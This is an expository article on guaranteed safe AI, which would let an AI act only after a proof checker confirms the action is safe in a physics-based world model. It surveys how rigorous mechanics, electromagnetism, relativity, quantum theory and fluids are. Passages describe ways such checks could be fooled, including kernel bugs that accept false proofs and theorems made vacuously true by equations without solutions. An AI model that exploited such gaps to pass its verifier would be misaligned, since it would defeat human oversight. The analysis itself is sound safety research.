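# How Much of Physics Is Rigorous Enough for Machine-Checked Proofs That AI Actions Are Safe

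## What a machine-checked safety proof about the physical world needs

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping advanced AI under control by mathematical proof. They would let an AI system act only after a separate computer program has checked a proof that the action will not lead to unacceptable harm. A proof can only be about mathematical objects, so it needs a mathematical description of the part of the world where the action takes place. Physics supplies such descriptions, but some are more rigorous than others. Some physical theories rest on complete proofs. Others predict experiments very well, although nobody has proved that their equations have solutions. Still others connect to the rest of physics through arguments that a mathematician would not accept as proof.

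In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches and defined its main terms. A world model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to an AI system's actions. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a program that checks a proof that the specification holds in the world model. Proofs are worth the effort because testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

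### The certificate

Suppose an AI system manages a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. It proposes to run the outlet pump at 3 cubic metres per second for the next hour. A sensor measurement shows that the current level is between 7.9 and 8.1 metres. Engineers know that the inflow stays between 2 and 3 cubic metres per second, but they don't know how likely each value is. They know from maintenance records that the pump fails in any given hour with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. As long as the pump works, water leaves at least as fast as it arrives, so the level cannot rise. The tank therefore stays below 10 metres for the hour with probability at least 0.9999, however the inflow varies within its range.

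That conclusion is a small safety certificate. The general form is:

$$\text{for every } s_0 \in I \text{ and every } P \in M(s_0,\pi): \quad P\big(s_t \in K \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T\big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

- $s_0$ is the state of the world at the start, and $I$ is the set of starting states that fit the sensor readings (levels from 7.9 to 8.1 metres).
- $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions. Here it is a single action, running the pump.
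- $M(s_0,\pi)$ is what the world model returns: a set of probability distributions over possible futures.
- $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $K$ is the set of acceptable states (levels below 10 metres), and $T$ is the time the certificate covers (one hour).
- $\delta$ is the probability of failure that people have agreed to tolerate (1 in 10,000).

The world model returns a set of distributions because it has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. The pump's failure rate is an ordinary probability. The inflow is known only to lie within a range, and the proof must hold for every value in that range.

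Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general definition in an appendix. Their world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over the next state and the next observation. Their safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model, and their verifier computes or estimates that number. For the tank, the number would be the smallest probability, across all the allowed futures, that the floor stays dry, and the system qualifies if the verifier places it between 0.9999 and 1. The paper adds that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the cautious side where possible. If the tank model ignored rain, the proof could be valid and the floor could still get wet.

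### From an online draft to a research programme

In December 2022, davidad (David Dalrymple's online handle) published an early version of the plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which proposed separating learning a world model, planning against it, and acting in real time. The draft rests on several explicit hypotheses. One is that AI can help produce a world model that is accurate enough for the plan's purpose and that humans would understand as well as they understand existing science. Another is that a formally verified algorithm could bound a policy's performance in that model, with AI speeding up the search for a proof but unable to affect its correctness.

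A commenter on the draft summarized the plan with the example of a request for two strawberries on a plate, identical in their cells but not in their molecules. Humans would build a model that ranges from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They would interpret it cautiously, as a set of models that hopefully includes one close to reality. Then they would ask for a proof that, in every model in the set, a policy has a high probability of delivering the strawberries with no other large effect. The plan therefore requires someone to work out the physics that connects quantum chemistry to plates.

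In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue for using proof to make AI safe because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and they cite a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI system they do not trust search for the proof and rely only on the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply this to physical devices as well as software, including locks, motors and DNA synthesizers. Any physical system can be approximated as a computation, but they list as unsolved the problem of bounding the approximation's error and translating that into a bound on the system's behaviour. They suggest formalizing the hierarchy of approximations that physicists use, with Kip Thorne and Roger Blandford's textbook of classical physics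 as a guide.

The 2024 paper, whose seventeen authors included Tegmark and Omohundro, merged these and related agendas into one framework. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency now funds work on it. By May 2026, Ammann had made cybersecurity the initial focus in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann expected trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up.

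### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model, only assumptions buried in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models that humans have proposed.
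- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps built with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena that are "formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws".
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Level 3 requires expert judgement about the tank equation, which any hydraulic engineer could supply. Level 5 needs no physics, so it suits properties of a program's output better than effects on the world. Level 4 involves the foundations of physics, and its requirements depend on the meaning of "sound abstraction", which a footnote defines.

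Let $X$ be the set of detailed states, and let $f$ be the law that moves a detailed state forward in time (it returns a probability distribution over $X$, in case the law involves chance). Let $A$ be a set of coarser descriptions, with its own law $g$, and let $a$ be the relation that links each detailed state to the coarse descriptions that fit it. The abstraction is sound if

$$f \,;\, a \;\preceq\; a \,;\, g$$

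where the semicolon means "and then". The left side lets the detailed world evolve and then describes the result coarsely. The right side describes first and lets the coarse model evolve. Soundness means that whatever the first route can produce is among the things that the second route allows. The coarse model may be vague or pessimistic, but it may never exclude something that the detailed law permits.

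For the tank, $X$ would contain the state of every molecule of water, air and steel, and $A$ would contain only the water level. The coarse law $g$ is the engineer's rule that the level changes at a rate given by inflow minus outflow. The rule would be sound only with a margin for waves, since a wave can spill over the brim even when the average level stays below it. A Level 4 certificate needs a proof from the laws governing the molecules that the margin is big enough.

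The definition requires a function $f$, so the fundamental law must already exist as a mathematical object that turns one state into the next. It also requires a proof of the inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest splitting that proof into modules, in the way that science describes fluids in terms of molecules, molecules in terms of atoms, and atoms in terms of elementary particles. Each of those steps then needs its own inequality. They name the "immense computational complexity" of producing and verifying such models as a main challenge. They do not discuss whether $f$ has been constructed for the theories in question, or whether anyone has proofs for the steps.

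They acknowledge that physics is unfinished, but argue that current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain domains and that quantum gravity, for example, has no apparent bearing on present AI systems. The specification can then require the system to stay within the domains where the theories hold.

They also do not apply their own scale strictly. They place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, shortly after citing aircraft controllers and epidemic simulators as examples of such models, though nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from the laws of physics. They allow levels to mix within one system, with rigorous models for the machinery and weaker ones for people. So a project can belong to the guaranteed safe family without using fundamental physics. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes such a project,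 in which agents would learn a model by interacting with their environment and build from it a symbolic abstraction, with measurable error, that a verifier could work on.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers on an eleven-level scale, which runs from no guarantee, through increasingly thorough testing, to sound bounds on the probability of failure and finally to proofs short enough for humans to follow. They regard only the top three levels as strong guarantees, and a formal proof is the most direct way to reach them.

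A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write definitions and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Lean and Isabelle are two widely used ones. Rewriting a piece of mathematics in a proof assistant's language is called formalization. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem tank {Draining Safe : Prop} : (Draining → Safe) → Draining → Safe := by
  intro rule fact
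  exact rule fact
```

The first line states the theorem that if draining implies safety, and the tank is draining, then the tank is safe. The second line names the two assumptions. The third line applies the rule to the fact, which yields the conclusion. *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture, has the same theorem with other names, and explains that the instructions after "by" build an expression, which is the actual proof. In this case, the expression is `fun rule fact => rule fact`.

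The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether such an expression is a valid proof of the statement. Everything else is outside it, including the tactics (the commands that build proofs) and any AI system that writes them. According to the Lean reference manual, "bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole". *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, relates this to the "de Bruijn criterion": a complicated program may search for the proof, but belief in the result should depend only on a small checker. Lean's kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own versions. Besides the official C++ kernel, a June 2026 presentation by Lean (2026) lists two in Rust and one in Lean itself. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

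Kernels can have bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026), dated 28 July, describe a flaw that let a malicious program get the official kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. An independent kernel called nanoda did not share the flaw but had an unrelated one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the official kernel's bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* traces the episode to a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. The supposed disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. The official kernel's bug was in the implementation, not Lean's underlying logic, and was fixed quickly. Such bugs still matter for AI safety because a verifier would have to check proofs written by the systems it is meant to restrain. The Lean manual's page on validating proofs already classes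 unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" and recommends extra checks for them.

Lean's documentation separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Even a flawless kernel can check only the first. In the example above, it would accept the same three lines whatever "Draining" stood for, because it has no information about tanks. The theorem assumes that draining implies safety, and support for that assumption has to come from physics.

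### Five things that rigor can mean

Physicists and mathematicians both speak of rigorous physics, and they can mean quite different things by it. For a theory that is to serve as a world model, it helps to ask five separate questions:

1. Definition: do the theory's equations describe a definite mathematical object, and are they well-posed?
2. Derivation: does the theory follow from a deeper one, with a known error?
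3. Computation: can a computer produce guaranteed bounds on what the theory predicts?
4. Formalization: has someone written the theory and the relevant theorems in a proof assistant?
5. Agreement with reality: does the world behave as the theory predicts?

Definition, derivation, computation and formalization are matters of proof. Agreement with reality is a matter of measurement, and no proof can settle it.

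An equation is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the starting data. Jacques Hadamard introduced these conditions in 1902, and very simple equations can violate each of them. Existence can fail after a finite time when a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own square, $dx/dt = x^2$. Starting from $x = 1$, the solution is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t = 1$, and the equation predicts nothing after this blow-up. Uniqueness fails for $dx/dt = 2\sqrt{x}$, which has both $x = 0$ and $x = t^2$ as solutions starting from zero. This equation describes a leaking tank with time running backward, and it has more than one solution because a tank that is empty now could have run dry at any earlier time. Continuity fails for the heat equation run backward, because ripples in the starting temperature too small for any instrument to detect can grow past every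 limit in an arbitrarily short time.

If the equations have more than one solution for the same starting data, the proof has to cover all of them. If solutions do not depend continuously on the starting data, no sensor can measure that data accurately enough to guarantee a reliable prediction. The most dangerous case is when the equations have no solutions, because a theorem of the form "every solution of these equations stays in the acceptable set" is then automatically true, and a kernel would accept its proof without an error.

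Level 4 requires a derivation with a known error. Many results that connect two physical theories prove that the error shrinks to zero in a limit, such as the number of particles going to infinity. But a real tank has a finite number of molecules, so a certificate about it needs a figure for the error at that number, over the whole hour.

A theorem that a solution exists may not give its value, so a safety proof also needs an enclosure, which is a computed set guaranteed to contain the true solution. An ordinary simulation doesn't provide one, because nobody has bounded its error. If the enclosure lies entirely inside the acceptable set $K$, the action is safe in the model. If part of it lies outside $K$, the action may be dangerous or the enclosure may be too wide, and the computation doesn't show which.

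A kernel can use a theorem from a journal only after someone has rewritten it in a formal language, along with every definition it depends on. This formalization adds no new physics, but it can introduce mistakes when the formal statement differs from the intended one.

A theory can do well on all four of these counts and still be wrong about the world. Newton's law of gravity gives a slightly incorrect orbit for Mercury, and more careful mathematics will not correct the error. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's early worry that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised.

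Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a policy proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one step per second and an error probability of one in a million per step, this lower bound is 0.996 after an hour, 0.92 after a day, and 0.07 after thirty days. For the tank, the allowance for model error reaches about 0.004 within the first hour, which already exceeds the 1 in 10,000 chance of pump failure, and a better proof would not reduce it.

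## Existence theorems for mechanics, electromagnetism, gravity and atoms

A proof about a water tank, a robot arm or a satellite can only use equations that have solutions. Four theories cover most of the physics of everyday objects: Newtonian mechanics, classical electromagnetism, general relativity and non-relativistic quantum mechanics. Mathematicians have proved that each theory's equations have solutions under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, the consequences range from harmless problems with point particles to serious ones for robots that slide and grip.

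### Newtonian mechanics

Newton's second law gives the acceleration of each body from the forces on it. If $x$ lists all the positions and velocities, the law takes the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x).$$

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which dates from the late nineteenth century, guarantees exactly one solution from a given starting point, for at least a short time, as long as $F$ satisfies a Lipschitz condition. This means that there is a number $L$ with

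$$|F(x)-F(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$$

for all states $x$ and $y$ near the starting point. In other words, the forces cannot change too sharply from one state to a neighbouring one. The two badly behaved equations in the previous section show what the condition does. The function $2\sqrt{x}$ is infinitely steep at zero, so no value of $L$ works there, and uniqueness fails. The function $x^2$ satisfies the condition near every point, but the required $L$ grows with $x$, which leaves room for the solution to blow up.

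The condition also gives continuity. Two solutions that start a distance $d$ apart are at most $d\,e^{Lt}$ apart after time $t$. This bound is usually far too loose to be useful. For a satellite 7,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, $L$ is about 0.0015 per second (with suitable units for velocity). Over a day, $e^{Lt}$ grows to about $10^{57}$, so the bound for a one-metre initial error is larger than the observable universe. Real orbit predictions are far more accurate than this, but proving that requires more than the Picard–Lindelöf theorem.

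The theorem guarantees a solution only for a short time, but a safety proof can extend that guarantee to the whole period. A solution can end only by leaving every bounded region in which the forces are well behaved. If the proof shows that the state stays inside one such region, with some margin, for as long as the solution lasts, then the solution lasts for the whole period and the certificate needs no separate existence theorem.

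**Norton's dome.** The philosopher John Norton devised a simple mechanical system that violates the Lipschitz condition at a single point. A particle sits at the top of a frictionless dome whose surface drops by

$$h(r) = \frac{2c}{3g}\,r^{3/2}$$

at distance $r$ along the surface from the top, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $c$ is a constant. Newton's law then becomes $d^2r/dt^2 = c\sqrt{r}$. A particle that starts at rest at the top can stay there forever. But for any time $T$, it can also sit still until $T$ and then slide off, following

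$$r(t) = \frac{c^2}{144}(t-T)^4.$$

Nothing happens at time $T$ to start the motion. Both motions satisfy Newton's law at every instant, including $T$ itself. Joseph Boussinesq discussed a similar dome before Norton, in 1878, according to *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena* (2020). Philosophers still disagree about whether the example makes Newtonian mechanics indeterministic or falls outside the theory. David Malament doubts that either answer is adequate.

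A recent result largely settles the matter for engineering. In *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* (2026), Chen and Kuo replaced the point particle with a rigid sphere of radius $\rho$. The sphere's centre moves along a curve a distance $\rho$ above the dome, and this curve is much more gently rounded at the top than the dome. The acceleration along the curve grows no faster than $g/\rho$ times the distance the centre has moved. This is a Lipschitz condition, so the sphere's only possible motion is to stay at rest. The result holds for every positive radius. Chen and Kuo extended it to some bodies of other shapes, and to soft bodies that have no stored energy to release.

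On the sphere, staying at rest at the top is the only solution, but it is unstable. Very close to the top, a small displacement can grow by a factor of $e$ every $\sqrt{\rho/g}$ seconds, which is about 0.03 seconds for a sphere with a radius of one centimetre. A real ball would therefore still roll off at an unpredictable moment. But a certificate can handle this uncertainty, which comes from the starting state, because it already covers a whole set of starting states.

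**Escape to infinity.** Newton's law of gravity for $n$ point masses is

$$\frac{d^2q_i}{dt^2} = \sum_{j\neq i} G\,m_j\,\frac{q_j-q_i}{|q_j-q_i|^3},$$

where $q_i$ and $m_i$ are the position and mass of body $i$. The right-hand side satisfies the Lipschitz condition for as long as the bodies stay apart. A collision between two of them does little harm, since there is a natural way to continue the motion afterwards. In 1895, Paul Painlevé proved that collisions are the only way in which a solution for three bodies can end. He conjectured that with more bodies a solution could end without one.

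Zhihong Xia proved him right in 1992 with a system of five bodies, whose motion Baez (2016) describes in *Struggles with the Continuum*. Two pairs of heavy bodies orbit each other, and a light fifth body travels back and forth between the pairs. On each trip, the pairs move further apart and the bodies within each pair draw closer together. The trips take less and less time, quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period, by the end of which the pairs have gone to infinity. The energy comes from the tightening orbits, which can release an unlimited amount because point masses can get arbitrarily close together.

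Mathematicians have since built examples with only four bodies moving in a plane. Such motions probably need perfectly tuned starting conditions and so have probability zero, but the only complete proof covers four bodies. The general question was first on Barry Simon's 1984 list of fifteen open problems in mathematical physics, and it is still open. Quaschner's *A general improbability result for non-collision singularities* (2026) proves this improbability for any number of bodies when every group that flies apart has exactly four members and different groups do so along different lines. According to *Blow-Up, Asymptotics, and Improbability of Collision Singularities in the n-Body Problem* (2026), nobody yet knows which motions of this kind are possible with more than four bodies.

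So nobody has proved that Newtonian gravity makes definite predictions even for almost all starting conditions. This hardly matters for a satellite certificate, because real bodies have a size and the proof can require that no two come closer than some minimum distance, which excludes both collisions and Xia's solution.

**Painlevé's paradox.** Painlevé found another problem in 1895, and this one is harder to dismiss. Imagine a stiff rod whose lower tip slides along a rough floor, like a piece of chalk that someone pushes across a blackboard. In the usual model of friction, the floor pushes up on the tip with a contact force $N$ and resists the sliding with a force $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. The tip's vertical acceleration is

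$$a = b + pN.$$

Here $b$ is the acceleration the tip would have without the floor, and $p$ is how much each unit of contact force changes that acceleration. The floor can push but not pull, so $N \ge 0$. The tip cannot enter the floor, so $a \ge 0$. There is no contact force once the tip lifts off, so at least one of $a$ and $N$ is zero.

One would expect $p$ to be positive, since pushing up on something normally moves it up. But friction also makes the rod turn, and at some angles this drives the tip downward. If $\mu$ is large enough, the turning wins and $p$ becomes negative:

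| | $b > 0$ | $b < 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p > 0$ | The tip lifts off | The tip keeps sliding |
| $p < 0$ | Lifting off and sliding are both solutions | There is no solution |

For a thin uniform rod, $p$ can be negative only if $\mu$ exceeds 4/3, which is more friction than most pairs of materials have. The threshold is much lower for a rod with most of its mass near the middle, so roboticists take the problem seriously. *Control of Painlevé Paradox in a Robotic System* (2019) cites an experiment with a robotic system and a study of jamming in simple models of walking machines.

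The bottom right cell of the table is the dangerous one for a safety proof, because if the model has no solutions, a theorem that the robot never hits anyone is automatically true. In the late 1990s, David Stewart showed that problems like Painlevé's do have solutions if the model allows the contact force to be an impulse, so that the tip can stop instantly, though there can be more than one solution. Another option is to let the rod and floor deform slightly, as real materials do, but then someone has to measure how stiff they are.

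### Electromagnetism

Maxwell's equations govern the electric field $E$ and the magnetic field $B$:

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial t} = -\nabla\times E,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial t} = c^2\,\nabla\times B - \frac{j}{\varepsilon_0},\qquad \nabla\cdot E = \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon_0},\qquad \nabla\cdot B = 0.$$

In these equations $\rho$ is the electric charge density, $j$ is the current density, $c$ is now the speed of light, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. If an engineer specifies the charges and currents in advance, in a way that conserves charge, then a solution exists for all later times from any starting fields that satisfy the last two equations.

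It is easy to see why there is only one. Take two solutions with the same charges and currents and subtract one from the other. The difference satisfies Maxwell's equations for empty space, so its total energy

$$\frac{\varepsilon_0}{2}\int \left(|E|^2 + c^2|B|^2\right) d^3x$$

never changes. If the two solutions start out equal, this energy is zero at the start and remains zero, so they stay equal. If they start out slightly different, they remain exactly as far apart, by this measure, as they were at the beginning. That is much better than the $e^{Lt}$ of Picard–Lindelöf, and it makes electromagnetism with known sources one of the best-behaved world models available.

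The trouble starts when charges respond to the fields that they themselves produce. The field of a point charge $e$ grows without limit close to the charge. The energy stored in the field outside a radius $R$ is

$$\frac{e^2}{8\pi\varepsilon_0 R},$$

which goes to infinity as $R$ shrinks to zero. For an electron, this already equals the particle's entire rest energy at about $1.4\times10^{-15}$ metres, roughly the size of a proton, and physicists know that the electron is not a sphere that large.

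Physicists dealt with the infinity by giving the particle a negative mass of its own, which cancels the excess mass of the field and leaves the value that experiments measure. In the simplest version, the resulting law of motion is the Abraham–Lorentz equation:

$$m\,a = F_{\text{ext}} + m\,\tau\,\frac{da}{dt}.$$

$F_{\text{ext}}$ is the force from everything except the particle itself, and $\tau$ is about $10^{-23}$ seconds for an electron. With no outside force, the law allows the expected solution $a = 0$, but it also allows $a = a_0\,e^{t/\tau}$, in which the acceleration grows by a factor of $e$ in each interval $\tau$. In the relativistic form of the law, such a runaway particle approaches the speed of light. In 1943, C. J. Eliezer found that under this law, two opposite charges moving straight towards each other never collide, but turn round and fly apart at ever-increasing speed.

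Paul Dirac, who derived the relativistic law in 1938, proposed excluding runaway solutions by adding a condition on the particle's motion in the distant future, according to *Dynamics of charged particles and their radiation field*. This removes them from the theory but does not help predict the future from the present. Jerzy Kijowski took a more promising approach, restricting how the field may behave near each particle. In 1998, Kijowski and two colleagues proved that, with this restriction, the starting data determine a unique solution for a short time, for any number of charges. As Baez explains, runaway solutions remain possible in this version too, and apparently nobody has proved that its solutions last for all time.

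Engineers rarely run into these problems, because in a model of a motor or an antenna the charge is spread through the metal and the current follows from a material law such as Ohm's. Describing individual electrons requires quantum mechanics anyway.

### General relativity

In Einstein's theory, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and the unknown in the equations is the metric $g$, which determines distances and times:

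$$\mathrm{Ric}(g) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Scal}(g)\,g = 8\pi\,T.$$

The left side measures curvature, and $T$ describes the matter and energy present. The starting data are the geometry of space at one moment and how that space bends within spacetime. These data must themselves satisfy "constraint equations".

For decades after 1915, physicists knew only particular solutions of Einstein's equations, most of them highly symmetric. In 1952, Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat proved that in empty space, any starting data that satisfy the constraints produce a solution for at least a short time, and that this solution is unique apart from the choice of coordinates. Her key step was to find coordinates in which the equations become a system of wave equations, which mathematicians already had methods for. Her later work covered equations that include matter. Bieri, Bourguignon and colleagues recount in *Yvonne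 Choquet-Bruhat 1923-2025* (2026) that the 1952 proof also resolved a long argument among physicists about whether the full theory allows gravitational waves.

In 1969, Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat and Robert Geroch proved that each set of starting data has a unique "maximal development", the largest spacetime that the data fully determine. Their proof used Zorn's lemma, which proves that an object exists without showing how to construct it. *On the Existence of a Maximal Cauchy Development for the Einstein Equations* (2013) gives a construction that avoids the lemma.

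If spacetime continues beyond the maximal development, the starting data do not determine what happens there. This occurs inside the Kerr solution, the standard model of a rotating black hole. Roger Penrose conjectured that it results from the solution's perfect symmetry, and that for typical starting data the maximal development cannot be extended. This is the strong cosmic censorship conjecture. In *The Strong Cosmic Censorship Conjecture*, Van de Moortel (2025) stresses that whether the conjecture holds depends on how smooth an extension has to be.

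If the extended metric only has to be continuous, the conjecture is false. Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk had proved that a continuous extension exists for any black hole that settles down to a Kerr black hole on the outside. In June 2026, Hintz proved in *Nonlinear stability of subextremal Kerr black holes* that slightly disturbed black holes do settle down, for every rotation rate below the theoretical maximum. Previously this was known only for slow rotation. If the extension has to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, the conjecture looks much more likely to hold. In *Non-linear instability of the Kerr Cauchy horizon near i_+*, Gurriaran (2026) proved a version of it for part of the black hole's interior, assuming that disturbances die away at the rate experts expect.

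According to Penrose's weak cosmic censorship conjecture, typical starting data do not produce naked singularities, which are places of infinite curvature that no black hole hides from distant observers. In the 1990s, Demetrios Christodoulou constructed naked singularities in a simplified model, the perfectly spherical collapse of one kind of field, and then proved that sufficiently rough disturbances destroy them. But in *Nonlinear stability of continuously self-similar naked singularities for the Einstein-scalar field equations* (2026), Zheng proved that some of them survive all small disturbances that are as smooth as the original data. In this model, the conjecture therefore holds when rough starting data are allowed but fails when the data must be smoother. *Weak cosmic censorship for the circularly symmetric Einstein-scalar field system* (2026) describes the general case as "completely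 open".

This has little bearing on AI systems on Earth or in orbit. Satellite navigation needs a small correction to its clocks for relativity, and safety specifications for these systems can leave out black holes.

### Atoms and molecules

Quantum mechanics describes particles by a wave function $\psi$, which gives the probability of finding them in each arrangement. Schrödinger's equation moves it forward in time:

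$$i\hbar\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial t} = H\psi.$$

$H$ is the Hamiltonian, an operator that represents the total energy. For a collection of electrons and nuclei with electrical forces between them, it is

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{\hbar^2}{2m_i}\nabla_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{i<j}\frac{q_iq_j}{4\pi\varepsilon_0\,|x_i-x_j|},$$

where $m_i$, $q_i$ and $x_i$ are the mass, charge and position of particle $i$. The first sum is the kinetic energy and the second is the potential energy.

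The solution of the Schrödinger equation is $\psi(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}\,\psi(0)$. This expression makes sense for every starting state, and keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, exactly when $H$ is self-adjoint. Most physics courses teach a weaker condition, symmetry, but a Hamiltonian that is only symmetric may leave the future undetermined until someone makes a further choice. For example, the formula for a Hamiltonian that moves waves to the right along a line segment determines what happens in the middle of the segment but not at the right-hand end. The wave could reappear at the left-hand end with its phase shifted by any fixed angle, and each angle gives a different self-adjoint operator and different physics.

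Tosio Kato proved that atoms don't have the same problem, even though the potential energy becomes infinite wherever two particles meet. For any number of electrons and nuclei, the formula above determines exactly one self-adjoint operator. Kato had the proof by 1944 and published it in 1951, according to *Tosio Kato's Work on Non-Relativistic Quantum Mechanics* (2017).

The physical reason is the uncertainty principle. Confining an electron to within a distance $r$ of a proton costs kinetic energy of about $\hbar^2/(2mr^2)$, while the attraction supplies only $e^2/(4\pi\varepsilon_0 r)$. As $r$ shrinks, the cost outgrows the gain. The precise form, for any number of particles, is that for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a constant $c_\epsilon$ such that

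$$|\langle V\rangle| \;\le\; \epsilon\,\langle K\rangle + c_\epsilon,$$

where $\langle K\rangle$ and $\langle V\rangle$ are the average kinetic and potential energy in any reasonable state. The potential energy can never overwhelm the kinetic energy, so the total has a lowest possible value. Xia's escaping bodies needed an unlimited supply of energy, and here there isn't one. Schrödinger's equation for atoms and molecules therefore has exactly one solution from every starting state, for all time, which is more than anyone has proved for the planets as Newtonian points. The number of dimensions matters, though. Baez points out that in a world with four dimensions of space the inequality would fail, and the Hamiltonian would again leave open what happens when particles collide.

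*Self-adjointness in Quantum Mechanics* (2020) reports that mathematicians have since proved self-adjointness for the great majority of Hamiltonians that physicists use. They proved it for Hamiltonians with very general external magnetic fields in 1981.

**Stability of matter.** Kato's theorem gives a lowest energy for each number of particles, but it doesn't limit how fast that energy falls as the number grows. Every charged particle interacts with every other, so one might fear that it falls like $-N^2$. Bulk matter would then be impossible as we know it, because bringing two lumps together would release energy out of all proportion to their size. In 1967, Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved that it falls much more slowly. For $N$ electrons and $K$ nuclei,

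$$E \;\ge\; -C\,(N+K),$$

with a constant $C$ that depends only on the charges of the nuclei.

The proof relies on the exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from occupying the same state. Solovej notes in *The Energy of Charged Matter* that there is no stability without it, as Dyson proved. If electrons and nuclei could all share states, the lowest energy of $N$ particles would fall at least as fast as a constant times $-N^{7/5}$. The binding energy per particle would then grow like $N^{2/5}$. For $10^{24}$ particles, or a few grams of matter, that is a factor of about four billion.

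Dyson and Lenard's value for $C$ was about $10^{14}$ in atomic units, where one would expect about 1. Their bound allows each particle in a glass of water to release over a million times the rest energy of a proton. The theorem was a great achievement, but its constant was too large to be useful to a safety engineer. Dyson later wrote that he and Lenard had hacked their way "through a forest of inequalities" without physical understanding. In 1975, Elliott Lieb and Walter Thirring found a much shorter proof that started from the physics and brought the constant down to a realistic size.

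### What existence gives a safety proof

The most rigorous kind of world model in the previous section required a fundamental law $f$ that turns one state of the world into the next. Kato's theorem supplies one for most matter at the scale of chemistry. The water, air and steel of the tank consist of electrons and nuclei, and $e^{-iHt/\hbar}$ is a well-defined rule for how they change. The rule leaves out nuclear reactions and effects that require relativistic quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles. Within its domain, the equations have a precise meaning and are known to have solutions, so a safety theorem about them can't be true merely because no solutions exist.

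But the rule is almost impossible to use directly. A single water molecule has ten electrons and three nuclei, so its wave function depends on 39 coordinates. Storing its values on a grid with ten points per coordinate would take $10^{39}$ numbers. Chemists use approximations instead, and Kato's theorem gives no bound on their error. The theorem also doesn't distinguish safe materials from dangerous ones, since it applies equally to a tank of water and a tank of nitroglycerine.

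## Existence and breakdown theorems for fluids

Nobody can use Schrödinger's equation to work out how the water in a tank will slosh, so engineers treat water and air as continuous substances, with a velocity and a pressure at every point, and predict their motion with the Navier–Stokes equations. Aircraft designers and weather forecasters rely on these equations, but for about ninety years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that one of the company's AI systems had proved that it doesn't, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

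### The equations

For a fluid of constant density with velocity $u$, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u \;=\; -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, per unit of mass:

- $\partial u/\partial t$ is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ is the extra change that a parcel undergoes because it moves to a place where the velocity is different. The two terms together are the parcel's acceleration.
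- $-\nabla p$ is the push from high pressure towards low pressure ($p$ is the pressure divided by the density).
- $\nu\,\Delta u$ is the friction between neighbouring layers, which smooths out differences in velocity. The viscosity $\nu$ is about $10^{-6}$ square metres per second for water.
- $f$ is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.

The second equation means that the fluid cannot be squeezed or stretched in volume. Without the friction term, these are the Euler equations.

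The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ causes the trouble, because it is quadratic in the velocity, like the right-hand side of $dx/dt = x^2$. Viscosity works against it, and the question is whether viscosity always wins. One useful fact holds for every smooth flow that dies away at large distances. Multiplying the first equation by $u$ and adding up over all of space makes the pressure and the quadratic term drop out:

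$$\frac{d}{dt}\int \tfrac12|u|^2 \;=\; -\nu\int|\nabla u|^2 + \int f\cdot u.$$

So the kinetic energy changes only through friction and through the work done by the outside force.

### What mathematicians knew before 2026

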